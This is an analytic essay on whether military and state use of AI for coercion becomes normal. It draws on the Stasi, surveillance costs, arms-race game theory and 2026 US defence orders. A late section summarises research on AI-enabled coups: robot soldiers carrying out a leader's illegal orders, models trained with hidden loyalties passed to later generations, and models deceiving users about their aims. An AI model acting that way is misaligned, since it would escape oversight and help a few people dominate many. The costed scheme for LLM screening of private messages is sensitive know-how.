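# Military and State Use of AI for Coercion: Does It Become Normal, and What Is the Evidence?

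## What do coercion, subjugation and normalisation mean here?

Military and state use of AI for coercion means that armed forces, police or security services use artificial intelligence (AI) to make people comply by force or the threat of it. AI here means software that learns patterns from data and uses them to make predictions, recommendations or decisions. Armies use it to pick targets and guide weapons, police forces to find wanted faces in a crowd, and security services to identify people who might oppose the government. Both democracies and dictatorships use AI in these ways. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems in six countries, including number-plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in the United Kingdom and a police data platform in China. It finds features that help authoritarian practices in both kinds of regime.

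Critics of military and state uses of AI object to particular strikes and wrongful arrests. Many also fear that such uses will gradually become routine, that hardly anyone will question them, and that a few people could then dominate many. Whether the evidence supports that fear depends partly on what "normalisation" and "subjugation" mean, because a practice can spread without people accepting it, and they can accept it without a few people dominating the rest.

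### Coercion, repression and subjugation

Coercion is getting people to comply by force or by a credible threat of it. Kiener's encyclopedia entry, *Coercion*, distinguishes physical coercion, such as imprisonment, from coercion through threats, where the victim performs the act, as when a robber demands money at gunpoint. Philosophers disagree about whether legitimate threats count. If a police officer tells an armed man to drop his gun or be shot, some say this is not coercion because only wrongful threats coerce, while others say it plainly is. A definition that includes legitimate threats suits the study of governments, because it lets an observer establish that a state is coercing people before deciding whether it should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* adds that few people think coercion is always unjustified, since no society seems able to function without some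 authorised use of it.

In the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 account, a coercer must communicate that some action will bring a bad consequence, and the target must believe this and hold back partly for that reason. A surveillance camera alone does not meet these conditions, but it becomes part of coercion when people know that the government punishes what its cameras record, because the threat is then credible.

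Repression is coercion by a government against people under its rule, to deter or punish opposition. A lawful arrest is a borderline case. *The Strategic Use of State Repression and Political Violence* (deMeritt, 2016), a review of the research, treats coercion as repressive when it violates freedoms such as speech and assembly, breaches due process, or threatens people's physical safety. Arresting a burglary suspect on good evidence does none of these. But if police arrest a protest organiser for a trivial offence that they overlook in everybody else, the arrest serves to punish opposition, even if the offence is real and the paperwork is in order. The same face recognition software could find both suspects, so inspecting the software would not reveal which arrest was repressive.

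A blockade is coercion without repression. The United States blockaded Iranian shipping and ports in the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026. *U.S. Officially Ends Maritime Blockade of Iran* (Schuler, 2026) reported its end in June, and Defense News' *US to begin enforcing maritime blockade on Iran on Tuesday* (2026) reported in July that enforcement was about to begin again. By 13 August, American forces had redirected more than 55 commercial vessels, according to MarineLink's *US Looks to Maintain Iranian Naval Blockade "Indefinitely"* (2026), which described the blockade as economic pressure in support of failed negotiations. Ships' captains complied under threat of force, and Washington wanted Iran's government to give way too. But Iranians do not live under American rule, and the blockade could stop again, as it did in June.

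Subjugation is lasting domination of a population that has no effective way to resist, remove or hold to account those who rule it. The word is used in the law of decolonisation, where the United Nations (1960) General Assembly condemned "alien subjugation, domination and exploitation" as a denial of fundamental rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), many philosophers hold that domination consists in having unconstrained power, whether or not anyone exercises it. An enslaver who leaves the people he enslaves alone still dominates them, because he could interfere whenever he chose. By the same reasoning, a population may be subjugated even when its rulers are leaving it alone. But any group of people could gang up on any individual, and if that possibility were enough, domination would be everywhere and nobody could sensibly complain of it. To avoid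 being that broad, the definition requires that domination last and that the population have no effective remedy.

Military occupation is hard to classify as coercion or subjugation. The International Court of Justice's *Legal Consequences arising from the Policies and Practices of Israel* (2024) describes occupation as a temporary response to military necessity that cannot transfer sovereignty, but the law of occupation sets no time limit. An occupier that hands power back after two years has coerced a population without subjugating it. The Palestinian territory had been occupied for more than 57 years when the court gave its opinion. The court found Israel's continued presence unlawful because of annexation and the denial of self-determination, not because of its length alone, and held that an occupier may not leave a population in suspension indefinitely. The opinion is advisory, and one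 judge dissented. The court's reasoning depends on how long the control lasts and whether the people under it can ever end it. The definition of subjugation given above relies on similar facts, though the court was not applying that definition.

### What normalisation is, and how to recognise it

A norm is a shared expectation about what behaviour is acceptable for a given kind of actor (Finnemore and Sikkink, *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, 1998). Normalisation is when a disputed or exceptional use becomes routine and no longer needs special justification.

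Normalisation differs from adoption, legalisation and public approval. Jurkovich (2019), in *What Isn't a Norm?*, gives the example of Americans drinking coffee in the morning, which is common but not a norm, since nobody shames the person who skips it. A practice can even be common and condemned, as bribery is in many countries. A practice can also be legal but rare. Some states keep the death penalty in law but have executed nobody for decades. The United States has ratified the convention against torture, yet in a 2016 Reuters poll that Jurkovich cites, 63 percent of American respondents called torture "often" or "sometimes" justified, and only 15 percent thought it never was. The poll measures opinion, not how often American officials torture anyone or whether they would have to explain themselves if they did.

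The most useful of these clues is who has to explain themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that the United States kept giving reasons for its landmines in South Korea. They infer that it recognised an emerging norm against landmines, since otherwise it would not have needed to mention them. Jurkovich is more cautious. People also give moral reasons for generous acts that nobody required of them, so a justification alone proves little. She looks instead at whether others react when somebody breaks the supposed rule. The two tests work better together. Normalisation is well advanced when users have stopped justifying a practice and hardly anyone penalises them for it.

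Four signs make this easier to observe:

1. The use is routine.
2. Objectors, not users, must justify themselves.
3. Budgets, doctrine or law have the use built into them.
4. The use survives an exposed failure.

Scholars of international norms use overlapping criteria. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) lists legal character and institutionalisation, compliance and implementation, and agreement among the parties, and notes that scholars who choose different criteria have often reached competing conclusions. That is a reason to look for all four signs before calling a practice normal. The fourth is the hardest to meet, because a scandal gives opponents their best chance to stop a practice.

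Police fingerprinting shows all four. Officers in most countries routinely take prints from arrested suspects, and a suspect needs a reason to refuse, while the officer needs none to ask. Scotland Yard has had a fingerprint bureau since 1901, and the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 sets out when police in England and Wales may take prints without consent. American police continued fingerprinting after a public failure in 2004, when the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and detained him for about two weeks. The FBI apologised. Some aspects of the practice are still disputed. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the United Kingdom could not indefinitely keep the prints and DNA of people whom no court had convicted, which limited what police could store but not when they could take prints. *Norm internalisation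 revisited* (2020) argues that even settled norms remain open to contest, so a few lawsuits and critics do not show that normalisation has failed.

### Five kinds of system

Arguments about "military AI" often group together systems that have little in common. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one type may not apply to another. Five types matter most for coercion, and governments often combine them.

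Biometric recognition identifies people by their bodies, most often by the face. Software converts a photograph into a list of numbers that describes the person's features, then searches a database for similar lists. It returns likely matches, and the operator sets how close a match must be. If a camera wrongly flags one passer-by in a thousand and 50,000 people walk past in a day, police receive about 50 false alerts, however few wanted people are in the crowd. The company Clearview AI claims to hold 10 billion facial images collected from the internet, including 2 billion from Russian social media. It has offered its service to Ukraine, where Wood and colleagues think the likely uses include identifying the dead and screening people at checkpoints.

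A data-fusion platform combines records that were previously held separately. One agency may hold number-plate sightings, another tax files and a third phone records. The platform links records about the same person, vehicle or place and lets an official search them all at once. Its power comes largely from these links, because records that reveal little on their own can together show where someone sleeps and whom they meet. MetaConstellation, a military product of the American company Palantir, draws on satellites, radar, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Palantir says users can set rules that trigger alerts and ask the system questions in plain English.

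Decision-support systems gather data and recommend actions, such as targets, for a person to approve. Armed forces have had them since the 1970s. Engineers wrote the rules for the early systems by hand, while newer ones learn their rules from examples. Israel's Lavender, which journalists have described from interviews with intelligence analysts, scores people on phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address, and ranks them by how likely they are to pose a threat. A person still formally makes the decision, but automation bias can lead them to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Human control means that a person has informed and effective influence over a decision to use force, so an officer who approves every name on a list may not be exercising it.

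An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Missiles that seek out enemy radar have done this for decades. AI allows such weapons to recognise more kinds of target in more cluttered surroundings. The Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones sells a module that keeps a drone on course to its target after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. If the pilot had already chosen the target, the drone is barely autonomous in this sense, so Wood and colleagues see reliability as the main worry with such limited systems. More ambitious projects would give an aircraft a broad goal and let it plan its own attack.

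Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most are large language models, which developers train to predict text and then to follow instructions. An officer can use one as an analyst, giving it a month of intercepted messages, for example, and getting back a summary or an answer to a question. When used as an agent, the model can also search databases, run programs and send messages, working towards a goal in steps and choosing each step based on the result of the last. The other four kinds of system mostly serve a purpose specified in advance, but a frontier model that helps a student with an essay can also sort a population's private messages by political opinion, if its developer permits that or cannot prevent it.

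### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting these uses to become normal, and perhaps dangerous to freedom, runs as follows:

1. Motive: governments want to win wars and stay in power, and AI promises to help them do both.
2. Means: AI gives governments coercive abilities that they lacked, or makes old ones much cheaper.
3. Norm change through use: repeated use alters what people regard as acceptable.
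4. Weak restraints: laws, elections, company policies and public opinion are too weak to reverse the change.

Conclusion: coercive uses of AI become routine and hardly questioned, and may allow a few people to dominate many.

The premise about motive looks the safest, but some of its support is weaker than it seems. deMeritt calls the wish to remain in power the "axiom" of repression research, meaning that scholars assume it rather than test it. Her review also says that leaders lose less by repressing than by making concessions, although repression hurts them more in a democracy, where voters can punish it. The premise would be doubtful if governments that faced serious threats and could afford these systems regularly declined them without being forced to.

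On the means of coercion, Sania and colleagues describe a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of surveillance. The evidence would go against this premise if AI systems caught no more opponents, or hit no more military targets, than ordinary methods at the same cost, perhaps because staff used the time saved to check false alarms. A large purchase order is not enough to show that the systems work, because it proves only that a government expected results.

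The claim about norm change is that using AI for coercion makes people more willing to accept it. Growing use is not evidence for this, because use could grow while every new deployment was still contested. How use might wear down objections is a separate question. The claim would be weaker if a use had been widespread for years but its users still had to defend it each time and scandals still ended programmes. It would also be weaker if acceptance regularly came before use, because use could not then have caused it.

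Evidence against the premise about restraints would include lasting reversals, such as a ban that held through an emergency, or a system that a government withdrew and did not bring back under another name. The record for older forms of repression is mixed. *The Death and Life of State Repression* examines spells of repression between 1976 and 2006 and finds that they are slow to change. It finds no support for the idea that shaming, international law, military intervention or economic sanctions end them, but it does find that democratisation reduces and stops most kinds of repression. So some of the most commonly proposed restraints look weak, while changes in who holds power, and on what terms, look considerably stronger.

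The conclusion contains two claims that need different evidence. The modest claim is that these uses become routine, and the four signs are enough to test it. The strong claim is that they lead to lasting subjugation, which does not follow even if all four premises are true. Police fingerprinting, for example, met every test of normalisation in countries where voters still remove governments. The strong claim needs the further premise that AI disables the means by which people resist or replace their rulers, for instance by letting a leader coerce a population with few willing helpers. "Weak restraints" also means something different for each claim. The modest claim requires only that nobody manages to withdraw a particular system. The strong claim requires that courts, elections, protest and disobedience within the security forces all stop working as checks on the rulers themselves for a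 long time.

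## Why would a government turn to AI for coercion?

Governments have always used soldiers, police officers and informers to win wars and stay in power, so those aims alone do not explain why a government would choose AI instead. One explanation is that AI makes it cheap to watch people, so governments will watch more of them. Another is that a government adopts AI because it fears that other governments will. The first explanation matters most for a government's control of its own population and the second for armies.

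### What it took to watch East Germany

The Stasi, the secret police of communist East Germany, is the usual example of surveillance done by people rather than machines. On 31 October 1989, nine days before the Berlin Wall opened, it had 91,015 full-time staff, according to the historian Gieseke's *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*. The number of informers is less certain because the Stasi left only scattered statistics about them. *Begleittexte zum Foliensatz* (2026), a teaching text from the Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archives, estimates about 180,000 for 1989. Deutsche Welle's *Citizen Spies* (2008) cites the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs's figure of 189,000 and gives the country's population as 16 million. On these figures, the Stasi had one full-time employee for every 176 people, and one employee or informer for every 57 to 59.

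Many of the Stasi's full-time staff never spied on anyone. Gieseke classes about 51 percent as operational even under a broad definition, and the Bundesarchiv estimates about two thirds. The rest included guards, typists, medical staff and trainees. Officers also spent time managing informers. An officer picked a candidate, secretly investigated him, recruited him, and then met him every few weeks to collect reports and set new tasks.

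Shortages of money and labour eventually limited the Stasi's growth. Its staff more than doubled between 1968 and 1982, and grew fastest while relations with the West were improving. Gieseke finds no direct link between hiring and immediate threats to the regime. He attributes the growth to a permanent distrust of the population, and argues that only the supply of people and funds limited it. In January 1983 the minister, Erich Mielke, ordered a halt to expansion. He cited the strained economy, budget cuts and the small generation then reaching working age, and added that such a large staff was itself a security risk. Growth fell from about 4 percent a year to under 2 percent, and stopped in 1987.

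Cheaper surveillance matters most to a government that already wants it. East Germany's leaders wanted more surveillance than they could pay for, and a cheaper method would probably have given them more. West Germany was far richer but never built a comparable surveillance system.

### The price of reading a million people's messages

A rough calculation shows how far the price has fallen. Suppose that a government wants a language model to read every text message that a million people send in a day, and to mark anyone who seems to be organising opposition. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. The calculation rests on four assumptions:

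- Each person sends 50 messages a day.
- A message averages 40 tokens, or about 30 words.
- The model reads each person's messages in one batch, along with 500 tokens of instructions on what to look for.
- It replies with 50 tokens per person, enough for a score and a short reason.

For each person, the model then reads 2,500 tokens and writes 50, so for a million people it reads 2.5 billion and writes 50 million. The American company OpenAI lists its cheapest GPT-6 model, Luna, at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. At those prices, the reading costs $250 and the writing costs $25.

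| Model | Price per million tokens (read / written) | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $275 | about $100,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $5,500 | about $2 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $27,500 | about $10 million |

The number of messages is a guess, but doubling it would raise Luna's daily cost to only $475. For a population the size of East Germany's, Luna would cost about $1.6 million a year. A person who spent ten seconds on each message could read 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so reading the messages of one million people would take more than 17,000 full-time readers.

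The price is also falling quickly. OpenAI cut the price of its previous Luna model on 30 July 2026, from $1.00 to $0.20 per million tokens read and from $6.00 to $1.20 per million written, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less* (2026), a post on its developer forum. The same day's reading would have cost $2,800 before that cut and $560 after it. OpenAI also takes 40 percent off for work that can wait up to eight hours, which would bring the current figure down to $165. A government would be more likely to run a model on its own computers than to send its citizens' messages to a foreign company, so these prices are only a stand-in for its computing costs.

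### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that the government already has the messages in readable form. Getting them may be the hardest part. The government has to break into phones or compel phone and internet companies to hand messages over, and the companies can't read many of the messages themselves because of end-to-end encryption. People who suspect that someone is reading their messages will also be careful about what they write. The Stasi opened letters and eavesdropped on critics, according to its records archive, the BStU, but it still wanted informers. The Bundesarchiv says that 71 percent of them were assigned to watch a particular area of life, such as a workplace, where they could hear things that people would not put in a letter. A language model that reads messages is a poor substitute for these informers, though it is a good one for the people who opened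 letters.

Errors are another drawback. Suppose 1,000 of the million people are organising opposition, and the model identifies 90 percent of them but also wrongly marks 1 percent of everyone else. It would mark 900 people correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so about eleven in twelve of the people it marks would not be organising opposition.

Officers would still have to check the 10,890 people the model marks in a day. If each check takes two hours, that is a full day's work for about 2,700 officers. By Gieseke's count, the Stasi had about 2,900 operational staff for every million East Germans. On these assumptions, the model replaces the people who read messages but creates enough checking to occupy nearly as many officers as the Stasi had per million people. The actual workload would be smaller because the model would mark many of the same people day after day. The government could also have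 a stronger model screen the marked people first. GPT-6 Astra could reread all their messages for about $300, and would probably identify many of the jokes and song lyrics that the cheaper model mistook for plots. It could not resolve cases where the messages do not contain enough information to decide.

A government that is willing to punish innocent people saves the most from AI surveillance, because it can act on every name the system flags without paying officers to check them. One that must justify arrests in court still has to pay those officers. The fall in the cost of surveillance that Sania and colleagues describe is therefore very large for collecting and sorting information but smaller for acting on it, except where officials answer to nobody. These savings don't show whether such surveillance reduces unrest, which researchers have measured separately.

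### Rivalry as a game

An army may buy AI it would rather do without, because it expects its enemy to buy it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a way to check when this reasoning holds. In the example below, two states, A and B, each decide whether to adopt AI for choosing targets or hold back. The numbers are invented. Higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first in each cell.

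| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A adopts | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by adopting and 3 by holding back. If B adopts, A gets 2 by adopting and 1 by holding back. A does better by adopting in either case, and so does B. Both therefore adopt and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Better communication would not help, because A would break a promise to hold back even if it were certain that B would keep its own.

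Now change one preference. Suppose that each state would rather that neither had the technology than have it alone, perhaps because it fears accidents. The paper Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, from a study group at Harvard, warns that relying heavily on AI for military decisions could lead to unintended clashes and leave diplomats less time to resolve a crisis. A government that took this seriously might have the preferences of an assurance game:

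| Assurance game | B holds back | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A adopts | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B adopts, A still does better by adopting. But if B holds back, A now gets 4 by holding back and only 3 by adopting. It is therefore stable for both states to adopt or for both to hold back, because neither gains by switching alone. Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

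A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to hold back. Call that probability *p*. Holding back gives A an average of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), and adopting gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is at least as good when *p* is one half or more. The required probability is higher if being the only one to hold back would be a disaster, such as losing a war. If that outcome is worth −5 instead of 1, A needs to be at least 87.5 percent sure that B will hold back. In that case, a government can sincerely prefer a world without these weapons and still build them because it is only 80 percent sure that its neighbour will hold back.

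The two games therefore need different remedies. In the assurance game, states that can reassure each other, for example through inspections, can hold back without anyone forcing them. In the prisoner's dilemma, reassurance achieves nothing unless something also changes the payoffs. A 2-point penalty for adopting would be enough, since adopting alone would then yield 2 instead of 4, and adopting together 0 instead of 2. Repeating the game can also work. If each state threatens to adopt permanently once the other does, and each values next year's result at least half as much as this year's, neither gains by adopting first.

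All these remedies depend on finding out what the other side is doing, and secret programmes are hard to measure. In the 1980s, according to Gieseke, Western publications drawing on intelligence sources put the Stasi's full-time staff at about 25,000, less than a third of the true number. Checking whether a drone's software could choose its own targets would be harder than counting employees, because an engineer can change the software after an inspector leaves.

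The spread of AI does not show whether governments are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because two rival states could both adopt it in either one. Leaders' statements are a little more informative, though politicians have reasons to sound tough and diplomats to sound cooperative. The Belfer Center quotes Vladimir Putin's prediction that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and Donald Trump's promise to do "whatever it takes" to lead. Someone who wants to lead would presumably like to have the technology alone, as in the prisoner's dilemma. China's 2022 position paper on military AI calls for safety and control, and for national uses to serve humanity's shared interests, which sounds more like the assurance game. A better test would be whether a state gave up a system once it was sure that its rival had done so.

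The Belfer Center paper calls the integration of AI into armed forces "inevitable", and it may be right about the trend. It reports an estimate that military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023, and notes that smaller states can now license commercial models they could never have built. But in an assurance game, where each state would hold back if it expected the others to, believing that adoption is inevitable makes states more likely to adopt.

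The argument that a government must use AI because its rivals do is much weaker inside its own borders. If China reads its citizens' messages, France does not become less safe by not reading French citizens' messages. A French minister might argue that foreign spies or terrorists make such surveillance necessary, but that threat does not depend on whether other governments monitor their own people.

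### How Washington describes the race

The rivalry motive appears in official American orders from 2026. On 9 January the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued its AI Acceleration Strategy. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth calls military AI "a race" in which "speed wins", and tells the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people intend.

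Much of the strategy consists of practical orders. Hegseth sets up seven "Pace-Setting Projects". One of these, Swarm Forge, is to find new ways of fighting with and against AI. Another, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for managing battles, from campaign planning to strikes. A third, GenAI.mil, is to give the department's three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models. New models should reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement not set by statute. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use".

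The strategy also requires any office that refuses to share data with the department's AI chief to justify the refusal within seven days. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review, and the department will decide which AI systems to keep paying for largely by how much people use them and what effect they have. These rules match two of the four signs of normalisation, since they place the burden of justification on objectors and build AI use into budgets. They also give units a reason to use AI even when it doesn't help.

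On 5 June, President Trump issued an order to the military and the intelligence agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaces a Biden administration memorandum. Trump complains that earlier administrations slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors used AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". His stated aim is "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". He orders agencies to bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers and to make sure that no company can switch off or alter a system that American forces depend on. The Pentagon was then in a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on the use of its models. Trump also gives the secretary of war 90 days to update the department's directive on autonomous weapons. Small Wars Journal's *Speed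 Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed.

Trump's memorandum bars the agencies from using AI to censor free speech or to carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and commanders remain accountable for respecting the constitution and the privacy of American citizens. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American civil liberties group, calls this "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The limits are real, but they depend on current law. If Congress or a court allows a kind of surveillance, the ban on unlawful surveillance no longer covers it. The privacy clause also offers little protection to foreigners.

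Both documents fit the prisoner's dilemma better than the assurance game. Hegseth writes that the United States already leads and must extend its lead. A government that only feared falling behind might accept parity, or a treaty that guaranteed it, but neither Hegseth nor Trump proposes such a treaty. Still, these are orders to subordinates, and an official who wanted to negotiate limits would be unlikely to start by telling his own staff to slow down.

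### Why armies might adopt faster than companies

Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US military academy at West Point, argues in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026) that rivalry is only part of the explanation, and that armies also lack the constraints that slow adoption in other organisations. Hospitals have plenty of AI tools but adopt them cautiously, because a doctor who relies on an unproven one may face a lawsuit. Commanders are under pressure to adopt AI quickly, because even a small advantage in speed or precision can decide a battle. They also plan for the worst their enemy might do, so when nobody knows how much AI will help, they assume it will help the enemy a great deal.

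Sullivan also argues that other people bear the consequences of a government's mistakes with AI. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, knowing that some of the money would probably be wasted at taxpayers' expense. In Gaza, he writes, Israel's AI tools raised the number of targets identified from 50 a year to 100 a day, and civilians bore the consequences even if every target was lawful. Under the law of war, the expected civilian harm from a strike must not be excessive in relation to its military advantage. This test applies to each strike separately and no rule limits the total, so an army that finds more lawful targets can lawfully kill more civilians. For example, if an army may lawfully expect two civilian deaths in a certain kind of strike, 10 such strikes carry 20 expected deaths and 1,000 carry 2,000.

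Sullivan's example from Ukraine is less convincing. Brave1, a government-backed agency there, invites foreign companies to test weapons at the front, where they get feedback almost at once and do not wait months for permits. Sullivan argues that this shifts harm onto others, since Ukrainian soldiers and civilians suffer when a weapon fails. That is true of the foreign manufacturers, but the Ukrainian government is losing its own soldiers and has a strong reason to drop a drone that does not work. Armies fighting for survival probably get faster and harsher feedback than most companies do. The argument fits best where one side is much stronger and the people who suffer from errors have no influence over the army that makes them.

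Finally, governments face less pressure to slow their use of AI because secrecy hides its mistakes. A judge can notice a legal citation that a chatbot invented, but when a targeting system picks the wrong house, the evidence is often under rubble or in a classified file, and American courts may refuse to hear a case that would expose state secrets. Even the army may not know about the mistake. Sullivan cites military researchers who traced about half of the incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification, with officers' tendency to see what they expected as a recurring problem. The Pentagon's strategy also has classified annexes. Because secrecy can hide disappointing tools as well as dangerous ones, outsiders can't easily judge how fast armies are adopting AI.

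### Slow institutions

*AI as Normal Technology*, first published in 2025 by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for slow adoption. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but took time to spread. A later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, lists some of the "speed limits" that delay the economic effects of a new capability. However capable the model is, somebody has to build a product around it, organisations have to change how people work, and regulators may have to approve the result.

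Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about limits on how fast AI spreads mainly concerns the economy. If the same limits held for governments, coercive uses would spread slowly even where the motive was strong, and opponents would have time to organise. But a police force that buys a finished face recognition system avoids several of these limits, and Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for the military, which they say has "unique dynamics that require a deeper analysis" (quoted in Sullivan).

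Some of the best evidence that the exception is narrower than it sounds comes from the Pentagon's own officials. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, has stressed that the department has historically made too little use of AI. Trump's June order directs agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to their own staff. In September 2026, eight months after Hegseth's strategy, one official said that a task that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid subscription (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The official also said that GenAI.mil offered no way to connect other software to the models, and that they could not build agents with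 it or use it in an email inbox.

Another official told Vincent that staff may not bring a piece of work into the office unless they have run it through AI at least once. The rule was meant partly to make them learn, but it will also raise usage figures whether or not the work improves.

Progress is uneven even within the department. A Navy photograph from July 2026 shows the GenAI.mil task force teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents, two months before the official complained of being unable to build them. GenAI.mil is also mostly an office tool. The systems that help to choose targets, such as the Maven Smart System, are separate, and the department moved quickly on those. Michael said in September that all work on Maven had moved from Anthropic's models to other suppliers' models months earlier.

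Congress is another source of friction. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), written by a Navy lieutenant for the department's programme managers, observes that Hegseth's demand for wartime speed came with binding requirements in the annual defence act. Hegseth's board can waive the department's own rules but not the requirements in the act.

### Protective motives

Governments seldom describe these uses of AI as coercion. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a summary of the June order, says that AI can protect troops, make strikes more precise and reduce harm to civilians. These are plausible and decent reasons to want it. For example, an uncrewed boat can patrol dangerous waters without risking a crew. The Belfer Center describes warning systems that can pause an attack when they detect civilians near a target or the symbols that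 mark humanitarian sites.

A defensive motive does not remove the rivalry problem, however. The same boats that protect one country's sailors look like a threat to its rival, which will respond to the boats because it cannot be sure of the intentions behind them. A defensive motive also does not distinguish good governments from bad ones. The Stasi's staff swore to protect their country "against every enemy", and the ministry called itself the shield and sword of the ruling party. According to the Bundesarchiv, the designers of one version of its emblem moved the sword behind the shield to emphasize protection.

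A government may have to decide how much checking to give up for the protection it promises, because testing a targeting system for errors and checking a list of suspects both take time. Trump's June order calls for standard methods of testing AI systems within 120 days. Hegseth's January strategy lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove when they slow the fielding of new systems.

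## What changes if coercion needs few willing people?

A government can use cheap surveillance to identify whom to arrest, but it still needs people to make the arrests. A ruler who wants to break up a protest needs police officers who will charge the crowd, and one who wants to ignore an election needs officials who will certify a false count. These officers and officials sometimes refuse. Whether AI could lead to lasting subjugation depends largely on whether it would let rulers do without them.

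The argument that it would has four steps:

1. Rulers depend on soldiers, police officers and officials to carry out their orders.
2. These people sometimes refuse, and rulers hold back because they might.
3. AI systems could do the same work, and would obey.
4. Rulers who had such systems would therefore escape a check that has limited even dictators.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step of the argument. There is evidence about people refusing orders and machines obeying them, though much of it is indirect. The conclusion also assumes that nothing else would replace the lost check.

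### How a small group could seize power

The main statement of the argument is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It considers how a few people, or just one, might use AI to take over a state. The researchers have in mind systems that outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They argue that mature democracies seldom have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so a plotter would have to win over many people who have little reason to join. The paper describes three risk factors that could remove this obstacle.

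One is AI that openly obeys an institution's leader. In one of their scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robot soldiers, and the head of state insists on commanding them. The developers train the robots to follow both him and the law, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict, so the robots carry out some of his illegal orders.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. If the head of an AI company had replaced his engineers with AI, he could order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation would pass the loyalty on to the one after. An army might eventually buy such a system without knowing it was loyal to him.

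The last is exclusive access, where a few executives or officials can use far more capable AI than anyone else. They might design weapons without human staff who could raise the alarm, or hack robots the army already has. They might also get better legal and political advice than their opponents.

Open obedience could result, without any conspiracy, from a series of purchases that each looked reasonable, so it is the danger most closely connected with normalisation. Hidden loyalties are more speculative. Forethought noted in 2025 that developers could already train a model to deceive its users about its aims, but that the deception was basic and easy to discover. All three dangers would require AI much more capable than what existed then, but not a fully automated army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

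### Does refusal stop rulers?

The best-known statistics come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), which compared major violent and nonviolent campaigns against governments between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and the violent ones 26 percent. Stephan and Chenoweth attribute part of the difference to defection, when soldiers, police or civil servants withdraw their support from the government, for example by disobeying orders. Soldiers are more willing to change sides when the opposition is not trying to kill them. They also have more to fear, politically and personally, from shooting unarmed people than from shooting insurgents.

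Chenoweth and Stephan published a book under the same title in 2011. E-International Relations' review of it reports that defections by security forces raised a campaign's probability of success by 60 percent, while Levine's notes on the book give 60 percent as the share of larger nonviolent campaigns that won such defections. Both could be true, but neither would prove that defections cause success, because soldiers also abandon governments that are about to fall. Three confrontations between 1989 and 1991 give a better idea of what refusal can do.

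On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The authorities had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen, and many marchers expected to be shot at. Some militiamen had refused to serve. Three local party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. The local leadership asked Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer in time, and let the march pass. Nobody gave a clear order to shoot, so this was more hesitation by officials than mutiny.

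The orders were clearer in Moscow in August 1991. On 18 August, senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea, and the next day they sent tanks into the city. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building with a crowd around it. Officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit declined to storm the building, and several senior generals would not support an assault. Three protesters died during the night of 20 August, and the coup collapsed the next day.

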